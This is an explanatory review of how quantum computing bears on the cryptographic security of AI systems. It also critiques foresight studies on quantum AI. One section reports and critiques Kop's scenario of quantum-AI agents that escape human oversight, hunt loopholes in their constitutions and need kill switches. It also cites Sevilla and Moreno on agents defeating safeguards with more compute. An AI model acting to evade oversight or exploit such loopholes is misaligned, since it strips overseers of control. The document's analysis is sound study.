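# Quantum Computing and the Security and Governance of AI Systems: What the Foresight Studies Claim and What the Evidence Supports

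## What quantum computers can do to cryptography, and where AI systems rely on it

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of very small or very cold objects, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and computes by changing those states. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, whose first version appeared in 1994, showed that a large and reliable quantum computer would break the public-key cryptography behind almost all secure communication. AI developers use the same cryptography to protect their model files, their users' conversations and the software on their chips. Researchers and policy writers have therefore begun to ask what such a code-breaking quantum computer would mean for the security of AI systems and for the rules that govern them. Nobody has such a machine. Current quantum computers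 are "much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography", says the mathematician Andrew Regenscheid in *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's cryptographic standards.

### Qubits, and why they do not make everything faster

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. These amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Fifty qubits have about a quadrillion amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them.

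Measuring fifty qubits yields only fifty ordinary bits, which form one of about a quadrillion possible strings. Which string appears is random, and each has a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement also erases all the other amplitudes. *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications* (Rashid, 2026) compares an ordinary computer to someone who walks a maze one path at a time, and a quantum computer to someone who explores every path simultaneously. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* gives much the same picture. The comparison is misleading because someone who put every path of the maze into the qubits and then measured them would learn only one random path.

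Quantum computers are useful because of interference. Amplitudes that reach the same string by different routes add up, so a positive and a negative one can cancel. Shor gives a two-qubit example in which either of two starting states could lead to the reading 10 on its own, but a certain combination of the two never does. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, and people know how to arrange this only for particular kinds of problem. The gain also varies widely. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, note that it is usually just quadratic (a million steps become a thousand), but exponential in some cases, including factoring. For most everyday computing, nobody knows of any useful gain.

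Qubits are also fragile. A slight vibration or change of temperature corrupts them, and without correction a long calculation would accumulate too many errors to be reliable. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits, the individual hardware units, into one error-corrected logical qubit. They spread the logical qubit's information across the group and repeatedly measure whether neighbouring qubits still agree, which reveals errors without revealing, and so destroying, the information. This works only below a certain physical error rate, because above it each added physical qubit introduces more errors than the scheme removes.

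*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that Google's Willow chip, with 105 physical qubits, got below that rate in late 2024. The review estimates that one logical qubit requires roughly 250 to 1,000 physical ones, so a machine with 100,000 physical qubits would have about 100 to 400 logical qubits. Breaking public-key cryptography takes more than that, though estimates of how much more have been falling fast.

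### Three uses of cryptography

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The standard cipher is AES, usually with keys of 128 or 256 bits, and it protects most bulk data, whether stored or sent. Both ends need the key. Key establishment lets two computers with no shared secret create one by exchanging a few messages over an open network, and an eavesdropper cannot work out the result. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the contents.

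Visiting a website normally uses all three. The server signs part of the exchange to prove its identity, the two sides establish a key, and AES or a similar cipher encrypts the content.

Key establishment and signatures are both public-key methods, and both need a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. In RSA, which is still widely used, a computer can multiply two huge primes in an instant, but no known method on an ordinary computer recovers them from the product in reasonable time. In Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, a user applies the same operation to a starting element r times, publishes the result and keeps r secret. Finding r from the result is called the discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm can recover both the primes and r, so it breaks key establishment and signatures that depend on RSA, Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves. AES has no comparable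 structure for it to exploit.

### Shor's algorithm on the number 15

To find the factors of 15, we can pick a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide successive powers of 7 by 15. Dividing 7 leaves a remainder of 7, 49 leaves 4, 343 leaves 13 and 2,401 leaves 1. The remainders then repeat in the same order, so the sequence has a period of 4.

The factors can be computed from the period. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Euclid's procedure finds such divisors quickly even for enormous numbers. Some starting choices fail. For example, 14 has period 2, but 14 + 1 is itself a multiple of 15, so the method finds only the trivial factors 1 and 15. For a product of two different odd primes, however, at least half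 of the choices work, and after a failure one can pick again.

An ordinary computer can do all of that arithmetic. The hard part is finding the period, and this is the only step that Shor's algorithm uses a quantum computer for. For a 2,048-bit RSA number, which has about 617 decimal digits, the number of steps before the sequence repeats is typically itself hundreds of digits long, so no one can find the period by listing the sequence.

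To factor 15, the machine starts with a group of qubits that holds every exponent from 0 to 255, all with equal amplitude. (Shor's algorithm uses the power of two between n² and 2n², which is 256 for n = 15.) It computes the matching remainders in a second group. If a reading of the second group gives 4, the first group then holds only the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. These are four apart, but reading the first group now would yield just one of them and would not reveal the spacing. The machine therefore first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a repeating signal into its frequencies. The amplitudes cancel everywhere except at multiples of 256/4 = 64, so a reading gives 0, 64, 128 or 192.

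A reading of 64 or 192 gives the period directly, because 64/256 = 1/4 and 192/256 = 3/4 both have the denominator 4. A reading of 128 gives 128/256 = 1/2, which suggests a period of 2. A quick check rules that out, and trying small multiples of 2, as Shor advised, then gives 4. A reading of 0 is useless, so the algorithm has to be run again. An IBM group factored 15 on seven qubits in 2001, but they had used the known answer to simplify the circuit.

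The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows only slightly faster than the square of the length of the number being factored, while the running time of the best classical method, the number field sieve, grows faster than any fixed power of that length. Longer RSA keys therefore add little protection against a quantum computer. A similar algorithm, with two exponentiations and two Fourier transforms, finds discrete logarithms, and it also works on elliptic curves.

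### Grover's algorithm and the length of AES keys

Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, uses the example of finding a name in a phone directory that lists N names in random order. An ordinary search checks half the names on average. Grover's quantum algorithm needs about √N steps, or roughly a thousand for a million names.

In a list of four entries, each entry begins with amplitude 1/2. The machine flips the sign of the entry that meets the search condition, changing its amplitude to −1/2. A reading could not yet detect this change, because the probability of reading an entry depends only on the squared size of its amplitude. The average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4. The second operation reflects every amplitude about that average, so the three wrong entries drop from 1/2 to 0 and the right one goes from −1/2 to 1. A reading now finds the right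 entry with certainty. In a longer list, each round adds only an amount on the order of 1/√N to the right amplitude, so the search takes on the order of √N rounds. Grover also cites a proof that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on a list without known structure.

Guessing an AES key is a search of this kind. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so a quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of that number. An ordinary attacker would need as many guesses to try every 128-bit key, which is far out of anyone's reach. AES-256 therefore keeps roughly 128-bit strength against a quantum computer. By the same arithmetic, AES-128 would keep 64 bits, the figure that Mothukuri and Parizi give.

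Grover's algorithm probably does not threaten AES-128 in practice. Its rounds have to run one after another, as Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, so splitting the search among many machines helps much less than it would for an ordinary search. With 65,536 computers, each machine's work falls by a factor of only 256, instead of 65,536. Valsorda calculates that breaking one AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel, each with 724 logical qubits, even if very fast error-corrected hardware ran for ten years without a fault and used the most efficient AES circuit that he could find. NIST, in guidance that he quotes, expects AES-128 to "remain secure for decades to come", provided that nobody finds a new weakness in the cipher itself. Halving the key length therefore gives a pessimistic lower bound on the strength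 of AES, and AES-256 is safe even by that bound.

### The replacement ciphers

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) means public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rest on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, NIST published its first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment, ML-DSA for signatures, and SLH-DSA, a fallback signature scheme built on different mathematics. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. In the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, and so do (7, 5) and (4, 3). Finding the grid point nearest to some other point is easy with the first pair and harder with the second. In hundreds of dimensions,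 given only inconvenient vectors like the second pair, nobody knows an efficient way to do it, with or without a quantum computer. The two standards rely on this difficulty to hide a secret, adding small random errors to a lattice point and publishing the result. They use "structured" lattices, whose symmetries reduce the amount of data and so keep the keys short, as Quanta Magazine (2022) explains. No one has proved the underlying problem hard, and cryptographers are still attacking it, recently with the help of AI models.

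### One model, from training to use

A frontier model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A company can lock up the weights because they are a single digital object, while the know-how behind the model can leak in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a study it wrote with RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Encryption cannot block all of these attacks, since an insider with permission to read the weights doesn't need to break it.

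AES protects the weights on disk, and Shor's algorithm does not help a thief who steals the drive. But the AES key must be stored and sometimes transmitted, and if RSA or an elliptic-curve exchange protects it in transit, an attacker with a quantum computer can attack that exchange instead of AES. *Quantum Security Reference* makes the same point about AES-256 in general. Some developers also still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, though storage is moving to data centres only. Each extra copy adds another key to protect and another transfer.

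To serve users, the company sends the weights to other data centres. The sending and receiving computers establish a key, then use it to encrypt the file with AES. If they establish the key using RSA or elliptic curves, someone who records the whole exchange could work out the key years later with a large enough quantum computer and decrypt the weights. This strategy is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Users' prompts and the system's answers are exposed in the same way, because they cross the internet encrypted under a key that the user's device and the company's server establish when they connect.

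The chips that run AI models rely on digital signatures. A processor typically checks its maker's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that starts it up, before running anything else. It has to work on the weights in decrypted form, and some operators confine that step to a heavily protected area of the hardware, which SecurityWeek calls confidential computing. Before releasing the decryption key to such a chip, an operator can require an attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it is running. Machines also use signatures to verify updates to drivers, operating systems and the program that runs the model. A forger with a code-breaking quantum computer could pass off altered firmware, a false update or an impostor chip as genuine. The forger would need the quantum computer while the victim still trusts the old kind of signature, so recording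 signatures in advance would not help.

Hardly any of this is specific to AI. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* tells all organisations to look for cryptography in web connections, code signing, key storage and security hardware. An AI developer's inventory would be much the same, except that it would also include model weights, which are unusually valuable.

The law on frontier AI uses compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Quantum computers could do training work that such a count misses, or let someone forge the signed chip records that a regulator might use to check the count.

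## What the foresight studies claim and what they assume

A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) warned that it was "difficult, if not nearly impossible" to anticipate how AI and quantum technologies would affect commerce and defence. Lawyers, software engineers and alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have tried anyway. Some conclude that quantum computing barely matters for AI safety, while others expect it to put AI beyond human control within a few years. They disagree partly because they use the phrase "quantum AI" for different things.

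### Three meanings of "quantum AI"

"Quantum AI" can mean running a learning algorithm on a quantum computer, which researchers call quantum machine learning. It can also mean using ordinary AI to help engineers build better quantum computers. A third meaning is an attacker's use of both technologies separately. For instance, an attacker might use a quantum computer to recover the key to a stolen archive, then use a language model on ordinary chips to read through the million documents inside.

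The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Wenting He (2026), in *Entangled Frontiers*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, found no real-world demonstration of a quantum learning model that beats the best classical AI. Ordinary AI has done better as a tool for quantum hardware. The most advanced superconducting processors have error rates of roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent on two-qubit operations, while useful work in chemistry would probably require about 0.0001 per cent. Machine-learning models have shown promise in error correction because they recognise patterns in the noise and predict errors more efficiently than older methods. An attacker who wanted to use both AI and a quantum computer would lack only the quantum computer.

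The UNIDIR primer also sorts the field by whether the data and the algorithm are classical or quantum. A program that corrects errors on a quantum chip is a classical algorithm with quantum data. A quantum computer that learns from photographs runs a quantum algorithm on classical data. Both have to convert information between classical and quantum form, which takes a lot of time and resources. A fully quantum chain, from sensor to network to computer, would avoid the conversion, but it depends on equipment that nobody has. The scheme has no separate category for an attacker with both tools, because the two tools never need to exchange quantum information.

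Authors who switch between the meanings end up using evidence for one to support another. Rashid, in the University of Michigan memo of March 2026, writes that hybrid quantum-classical models are "outpacing classical supercomputers" in some machine learning tasks, and cites a blog post by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The example that follows is a German team that used reinforcement learning, a form of AI training by trial and error, to discover new quantum error-correcting codes. That is a good result, but the team applied ordinary AI to a problem in quantum hardware, and no quantum computer outperformed a classical one.

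*Why Quantum AI Won't Be Regulated Like Classical AI*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, predicts that fear of "cryptographic collapse" will dominate the regulation of quantum AI. But Shor's algorithm involves no learning, and a machine that runs it threatens encryption whether or not AI exists. Much of the regulation the essay predicts is therefore regulation of cryptography rather than of AI.

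### Surveillance and bias

Duke and Meils (2024), in *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age?*, quote an estimate that more than 100 US cities already merge data from doorbell cameras, licence-plate readers, utility meters and GPS in ways that can build profiles of individuals. They argue that doing this on a massive scale strains ordinary computers, and that quantum computers would remove the limit. A government could then pick out one person by their walk in millions of hours of footage, or one voice in a recording of a crowd. Police might detain people based on a model's predictions of their behaviour.

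Rashid expects much the same, along with faster deepfakes and more widespread bias. Bano, Ali and Zowghi (2025), in *Envisioning Responsible Quantum Software Engineering and Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose quantum fraud detector freezes accounts because of patterns that even experts cannot interpret. They also imagine a police force that increases surveillance of a neighbourhood based on estimates that nobody can verify.

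The surveillance scenarios assume that a quantum computer can process very large amounts of classical data quickly. Wenting He reports that specialists, by contrast, expect quantum learning to help most with hard calculations on fairly small datasets, and that classical systems already handle large ones efficiently. Moving terabytes into and out of quantum memory is slow. City camera footage is a very large body of classical data, so Duke and Meils have chosen one of the least promising workloads for a quantum computer.

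Another weakness in the argument about bias is that speed alone does not make biases more entrenched or harder to detect. Bano and colleagues reason that quantum AI could have both effects because of its "exponential computational power", but if a company trains the same model on the same data in an hour instead of a month, the model has the same bias. A faster machine could spread biased decisions more widely by making them cheaper, which is closer to Rashid's concern, but so could any cheaper chip. Rashid's memo cites nothing for its claims about bias and misinformation, and for surveillance it cites a news story about inconsistent judgements by ordinary AI.

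### Agents beyond human control

In *Quantum Event Horizon*, a June 2025 essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, the legal scholar Mauritz Kop expects AI agents to become smarter than people soon, and to become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years". These agents would be able to break classical encryption and use quantum simulations to forecast financial markets. Kop argues that no human could follow their trillions of operations per second, and that measuring their quantum states would disturb those states. He therefore wants people to decide in advance how to control these agents. He proposes an "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI" to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. Each agent would also have a "quantum-resistant constitution", a set of principles checked so rigorously that the agent could not use a quantum computer to find loopholes in them. A kill switch would force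 a rogue agent's quantum processor back into a classical state.

Very little of this depends on qubits. Ordinary AI chips already perform trillions of operations per second, and nobody oversees each one. The kill switch would disable the quantum processor, but Kop expects the agent to be smarter than people before it has one, so a dangerous agent would keep running without it. Grover's algorithm could speed up a search for loopholes only if the agent could run a precise test for a loophole inside the quantum computer, and even then the speedup would be quadratic. Kop also suggests that entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles, might let a "hive mind" of agents communicate. Standard quantum mechanics rules this out. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated in ways that ordinary objects cannot match, but these correlations cannot carry a message.

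A modest version of Kop's prediction is already possible. IBM and Amazon rent out time on quantum computers over the internet, as Rashid describes, and an AI agent could submit a job to one of them. The agent could not use it to break any encryption now in use. The alarming version requires a code-breaking quantum computer by about 2030, and Kop cites no source for that date.

Sevilla and Moreno reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2019. They treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up certain calculations. They argue that safety researchers usually do not need to know whether an agent will run on qubits, just as they do not need to know whether it will run on graphics chips or ordinary processors. An exponential speedup might let an agent defeat safeguards that hold against a slower one, but in their view a design whose safety depends on the agent never getting much more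 computing power was already unsafe. They allow exceptions where people monitor an agent's internal state. Such monitoring was a small part of alignment research at the time and has since become a much larger one. They call the paper exploratory and say they may have overlooked something important.

### New rules and a few owners

The Stanford Law School author uses a framework of 37 principles for AI to examine which ones would be relevant to quantum AI. Current AI law is largely about fairness and explanation because companies use AI to decide who gets a job or a loan. The author writes that quantum computers will "not evaluate job candidates, assess creditworthiness, or predict criminal behavior", and that regulators will therefore care about security, weapons and reliability instead. If a quantum simulation identifies a possible drug molecule, a regulator can test whether the molecule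 works without knowing how the computer arrived at it.

This contradicts Bano and colleagues, who expect quantum AI in hiring, policing and credit scoring. Neither side can cite a deployed system as evidence. The Stanford view fits better with the known uses of quantum computers, which are mainly breaking certain codes, simulating molecules and tackling some search and optimisation problems. It would be wrong if quantum machine learning turned out to work well on data about people. The author acknowledges that the essay is "both prediction and prescription", and considers the simulation of weapons probably decades away, if it ever comes.

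Several authors start from the fact that very few organisations own serious quantum hardware, perhaps a dozen worldwide by the Stanford author's count. Rashid sees power concentrating in a small elite in both the United States and China, and Bano and colleagues warn of "quantum colonialism". The Stanford author considers the same concentration useful, because a regulator can supervise a dozen rich companies far more easily than thousands of start-ups. Both views can be right, but the regulatory advantage doesn't extend to other countries, and most of the security scenarios involve a hostile government's own machine. The Stanford author acknowledges that the advantage would also shrink as the hardware became cheaper.

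Four of the studies take nuclear arms control as a model. Kop's proposed agency copies the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Rashid, the Stanford author, and Bano and colleagues suggest something similar. Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. The closest quantum counterpart in Rashid's memo is the helium-3 in the refrigerators that cool many current machines, and China already restricts exports of ultra-low-temperature technology. However, some companies are working on light-based quantum computers because these might run at room temperature, and an agency that tracked refrigerators could miss them.

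The UNIDIR primer proposes no governance scheme because it considers the technology too young. It covers military uses, including navigation without satellites, cyber operations and drone swarms, and expects gradual gains in the near and medium term. Its most distinctive concern is that quantum computing could make attacks harder to investigate afterward. With ordinary AI, investigators can inspect logs, freeze the model and replay the scenario. A quantum computation might leave no complete record to replay, which would make it harder to establish why a system classified someone as a combatant.

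### The studies compared

| Study | Method | Main claim | Arrival date | Assumed speedup | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Moreno, 2019 | Argument from three rules of thumb | Little relevance to current alignment research | None; leave open whether it precedes human-level AI | Usually quadratic, sometimes exponential | Named algorithms, complexity theory, three research agendas |
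| Duke and Meils, March 2024 | Scenarios | Broken encryption, mass surveillance, mind reading | 2030 | Large, unspecified | IBM's estimate, a law book, reports on existing surveillance |
| Bano and colleagues, March 2025 | Position paper | Hidden bias, opacity, concentrated power | None | "Exponential" | Earlier literature, imagined cases |
| Futurium (Kop), June 2025 | Argument, partly by analogy | Agents beyond human oversight | 2028 to 2030 | Not quantified; agents "exponentially more intelligent" than humans | Kop's earlier work, public views of AI leaders |
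| Stanford Law School, January 2026 | Argument from a legal framework | Security rules displace fairness rules | "Deeply uncertain" | Code-breaking in hours | Technical standards, existing laws |
| Rashid, March 2026 | Horizon scan | Existing AI harms grow, encryption fails | As soon as 2030 for code-breaking | "Exponentially faster" | Company pages, trade press, NIST, some research papers |
| He, July 2026 | Expert webinars and desk research | New military capabilities, weaker accountability | None | Gains on specific tasks | Expert talks, research papers, trade press |

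None of the seven studies is based on a systematic survey of experts. The UNIDIR webinars come closest, with five named speakers, all of whom also reviewed drafts of the primer.

### Where the dates and speedups come from

Duke and Meils take the year 2030 from IBM, which expects quantum computing to reach its "full power" by then. Rashid attributes the same year to NIST, but cites a draft plan for moving to new cryptographic standards. A date for retiring an algorithm includes a safety margin and is not a forecast of when someone will break it.

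In 2020, RAND expected post-quantum standards within five years and a code-breaking quantum computer in about 15, according to Digital Watch's *RAND publishes report on communications security in the quantum computing age*. The forecast for standards proved correct when NIST published them in 2024. The forecast for the computer points to about 2035 and has yet to be tested.

Some writers warn of a sudden breakthrough instead of predicting a date. The OECD's *Why quantum technologies matter for policymakers* (2025) raises the possibility of a "ChatGPT moment", an unexpected leap that exposes weaknesses in digital security overnight. Kop uses the same phrase four months later. The comparison draws attention to the risk but fits the engineering poorly. ChatGPT surprised the public, but it ran on data centres and methods that already existed, while a code-breaking quantum computer needs hardware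 far beyond today's. A better algorithm could still suddenly reduce the hardware needed, and Duke and Meils cite work by the New York University researcher Oded Regev as a possible example.

The speedups in the table have even less evidence behind them. Sevilla and Moreno tie each gain to a particular algorithm and warn that the exponential gains reported for machine learning come with caveats that may rule out practical use. Rashid mostly writes as if exponential speed were a property of the machine, as do Bano and colleagues. Bano and colleagues mention that Grover's gain is only quadratic and that speedups apply to "some problem domains", but their claims about bias still rely on exponential power. The speedup Shor's algorithm gives for factoring is almost no evidence of how fast a quantum computer would train a neural network.

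### The chain of assumptions

A typical study depends on most of the following assumptions: someone builds a large, reliable quantum computer by a certain date; the target has not finished replacing its old public-key cryptography; the machine speeds up calculations that AI depends on; and a particular actor gets to use it. Sevilla gave two such conditions in replies to readers of an online summary of his paper with Moreno. He saw little point in investigating further unless people were fairly confident that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) and that they would be "a core component of AI".

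Each step in the chain may look likely by itself even when the whole chain does not. The percentages here are illustrations, not estimates. Each is the probability of that step given that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Assumption | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds a code-breaking quantum computer | 90% | 90% |
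| It exists by 2035 | 50% | 45% |
| The target still relies on the old cryptography | 40% | 18% |
| A hostile government can use the machine | 50% | 9% |
| The machine also speeds up important AI work | 20% | 1.8% |

An attack on an AI company's keys or signatures requires only the first four rows, which multiply to 9 per cent. If the attacker must also gain better AI from the same machine, the figure drops below 2 per cent. Surveillance by quantum machine learning does not depend on the target having old cryptography, so the third row does not apply, and the other four multiply to 4.5 per cent. For recorded traffic, the third row must refer to the cryptography in use on the day of the recording, because later upgrades do not protect what has already been recorded.

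The links also affect one another, because more old cryptography would still be in use if a machine arrived early. Suppose that a fifth of the arrivals by 2035 come before 2031, and that the target has an 80 per cent chance of being unprepared for an early arrival, against 30 per cent for a later one. The average is the table's 40 per cent, but the early arrivals contribute 16 of those 40 points, or two-fifths of the danger. This is the best reason to take talk of a sudden breakthrough seriously even if one considers it unlikely.

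Fast progress in AI could make several links more likely at once. It might lead to an earlier quantum computer, expose flaws in the replacement ciphers and produce better quantum learning algorithms. Say that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of these three outcomes independently has an 80 per cent chance if it is fast and a 20 per cent chance if it is slow. Each then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying those overall chances gives 12.5 per cent for all three. But the chance of all three is 51.2 per cent if progress is fast and 0.8 per cent if it is slow, which averages to 26 per cent, more than twice as much. AI could also make another link less likely by helping companies replace their old cryptography sooner.

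Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the opposite direction, because anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting its causes into enough pieces and guessing low for each. The studies also list many harms, and only one has to occur for something to go wrong. If ten independent harms each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 40 per cent. The chain is therefore useful for testing a specific story, such as Kop's, but it is weak support for the claim that nothing will go wrong.

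### Companies with something to sell

Duke and Meils's article takes its deadline from a forecast by IBM, which builds quantum computers. In Rashid's memo, seven of the 45 endnotes cite IBM's own pages, and four more cite Google, Amazon and a quantum networking company. The memo's statement that the industry has entered a "utility era" comes from an IBM blog. The memo also cites a December 2024 CNBC story about Google's Willow chip, whose headline includes the words "the Tech Can't Solve Real-World Problems Yet".

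Openly promotional work uses similar language. *Quantum Computing and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, from the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry group, says that quantum computing has enormous potential that would rival what is now happening in AI. Public bodies can use similar language too. *Advancements in Quantum Computing with Policy Standards and Implications* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, promises a "paradigm shift" for cybersecurity and AI. *Quantum and AI* (Thomas-Raynaud and Barreneche, 2025) reports the OECD's view that the convergence of the two fields is among the most exciting developments in the area.

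Companies that build quantum computers benefit if customers think useful machines are close. Companies that sell new cryptography also have a reason to favour early dates, because their customers are buying protection against dangerous machines. These dates may still be right, since hardware companies know their own machines best, but a forecast from IBM needs to be checked against a source with no commercial interest in it.

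Commercial funding does not determine an author's findings, either. Microsoft helps fund the UNIDIR programme behind *Entangled Frontiers*, and the primer's section on quantum sensors draws mainly on a talk by a vice-president of SandboxAQ, a company that develops navigation systems using these sensors. According to a footnote, its claim that these systems are already reaching the market relies on his word. Yet the primer states more plainly than anything else in this literature that quantum machine learning has not beaten ordinary AI in the real world. Sevilla went further against his own interest. After writing a paper on quantum computing and alignment, he weakly advised others against making a career of the subject and funders against supporting it.

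### The case for starting early

Kop mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer by the time they are clear. Rashid gives the examples of social media and AI, where regulation began only after the harms had reached millions of people. Duke and Meils add that agreement takes time. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set a target of 2035 for moving federal agencies to quantum-resistant cryptography, which allows 13 years for one government to change its own systems.

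For cryptography this case is strong, even if a code-breaking machine is unlikely to arrive soon. In Inside Quantum Technology's *Rand Research Advises U.S. Government to Act Quickly to Coordinate Security Risks*, Michael Vermeer of RAND warned that secure communication might become impossible "without major, disruptive changes" if the machine arrived before the defences. He also thought the United States very likely had enough time. With the illustrative 9 per cent from the table, a company that stands to lose $1 billion could reasonably spend up to $90 million on a complete defence. The company can also buy that defence now, without knowing who will build the machine or whether it will ever help AI.

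The case for detailed rules on quantum AI agents is much weaker, because nobody can yet describe the system that the rules would govern. Cheap research is easier to justify. One reader suggested to Sevilla that knowing which kinds of machine learning would gain most from quantum computers could help people forecast AI progress and choose between research agendas. Sevilla agreed, and said he would be "medium excited" about somebody looking into it informally. His paper with Moreno also raises the possibility that quantum computers could make ordinary AI more powerful. They are naturally suited to simulating materials, and better materials could lead to better ordinary chips.

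## How large a code-breaking quantum computer must be, and when one might exist

Whether anyone has a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035 depends partly on how large the machine has to be. The size estimates given here are all calculations for machines that nobody has built. In 2019 the best estimate for breaking one 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits. The figure fell below one million in 2025 and to around 100,000 in 2026, although the newest designs would run for longer and assume different hardware.

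### How to size a machine that does not exist

An estimate starts from a circuit, a fixed sequence of operations on logical qubits. The researcher counts the largest number of logical qubits in use at once and the number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. For example, to add 1 to a three-digit binary number, a quantum computer flips the top digit if the lower two are both 1, then flips the middle digit if the lowest is 1, then flips the lowest. Only the first of these operations is a Toffoli gate, and on an error-corrected machine it requires far more resources than the other two. Each Toffoli gate uses up a magic state, a specially prepared set of qubits that a separate part of the machine has to produce and purify. The Toffoli count therefore largely determines the running time.

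The clearest worked example is *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, which the Google researcher Craig Gidney published in 2025. Gidney assumes a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations, and a round of error checks every microsecond.

In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to run Shor's algorithm without storing a full remainder after division by the RSA number, which would seem to take at least 2,048 qubits. Their method calculates with small remainders instead. For instance, 17 × 23 leaves remainders of 6, 4 and 6 when divided by 7, 9 and 11. A computer can find these from the remainders of 17 and 23 without calculating the product, 391, which is the only whole number below 693 that has all three remainders. Gidney's version goes through about 20,000 21-bit primes one at a time,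 adds each prime's contribution to a running total, and keeps only the top 33 bits of the total. The result is slightly wrong, but the error is too small to stop the algorithm from finding the period it needs.

This takes about 1,400 logical qubits. Of these, 1,280 hold the exponent and are mostly idle, while 131 do the arithmetic.

Gidney next works out how reliable each logical qubit must be. One run lasts about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds of error checks. With 1,600 logical qubits, a rounded-up figure that includes workspace, there are about 7 × 10¹³ chances for one to fail. Gidney aims for one failure per 10¹⁵ chances, which gives each run a 93 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. At the assumed error rate, each active logical qubit then needs a patch of 1,352 physical qubits. Idle ones can be packed more tightly and need 430 each.

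| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace and six magic-state factories | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds the total up to a million to leave some slack.

The six factories together supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. Adding a 33-bit number takes 32 of these gates, or 800 microseconds, and cleaning up afterwards takes up to 800 more. Gidney rounds the total up to 2 milliseconds. Looking up a number in a precomputed table also takes about 2 milliseconds. The longest loop does one lookup and one addition for each of 214 slices of the exponent, and repeats this for every prime. That is more than 4 million rounds of 4 milliseconds, or nearly five hours. The other steps bring the run to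 12.07 hours.

Gidney saves qubits by using a short exponent that reveals only part of the answer in each run, so the attacker needs 9.2 runs on average. Allowing for runs spoiled by errors, the whole attack takes 4.96 days on hardware that completes each round of error checks in a microsecond. If each round took a millisecond, the same attack would take more than 13 years.

### Two decades of falling estimates for RSA

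In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) collected earlier estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048. A 2009 estimate required 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days, a 2012 estimate required a billion for about a day, and a 2019 estimate required 170 million for a day. Their own design required 20 million qubits for eight hours, which they called a ballpark figure with large systematic uncertainties. The older papers assumed different error rates and speeds, so some of the differences between estimates overstate or understate the actual improvement.

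The 2019 and 2025 estimates are easier to compare because Gidney kept the hardware assumptions the same, so the twentyfold drop in qubits came entirely from better methods. About a factor of four came from the arithmetic, and the rest came from denser storage and smaller magic-state factories. The new methods lengthen the attack from eight hours to most of a week.

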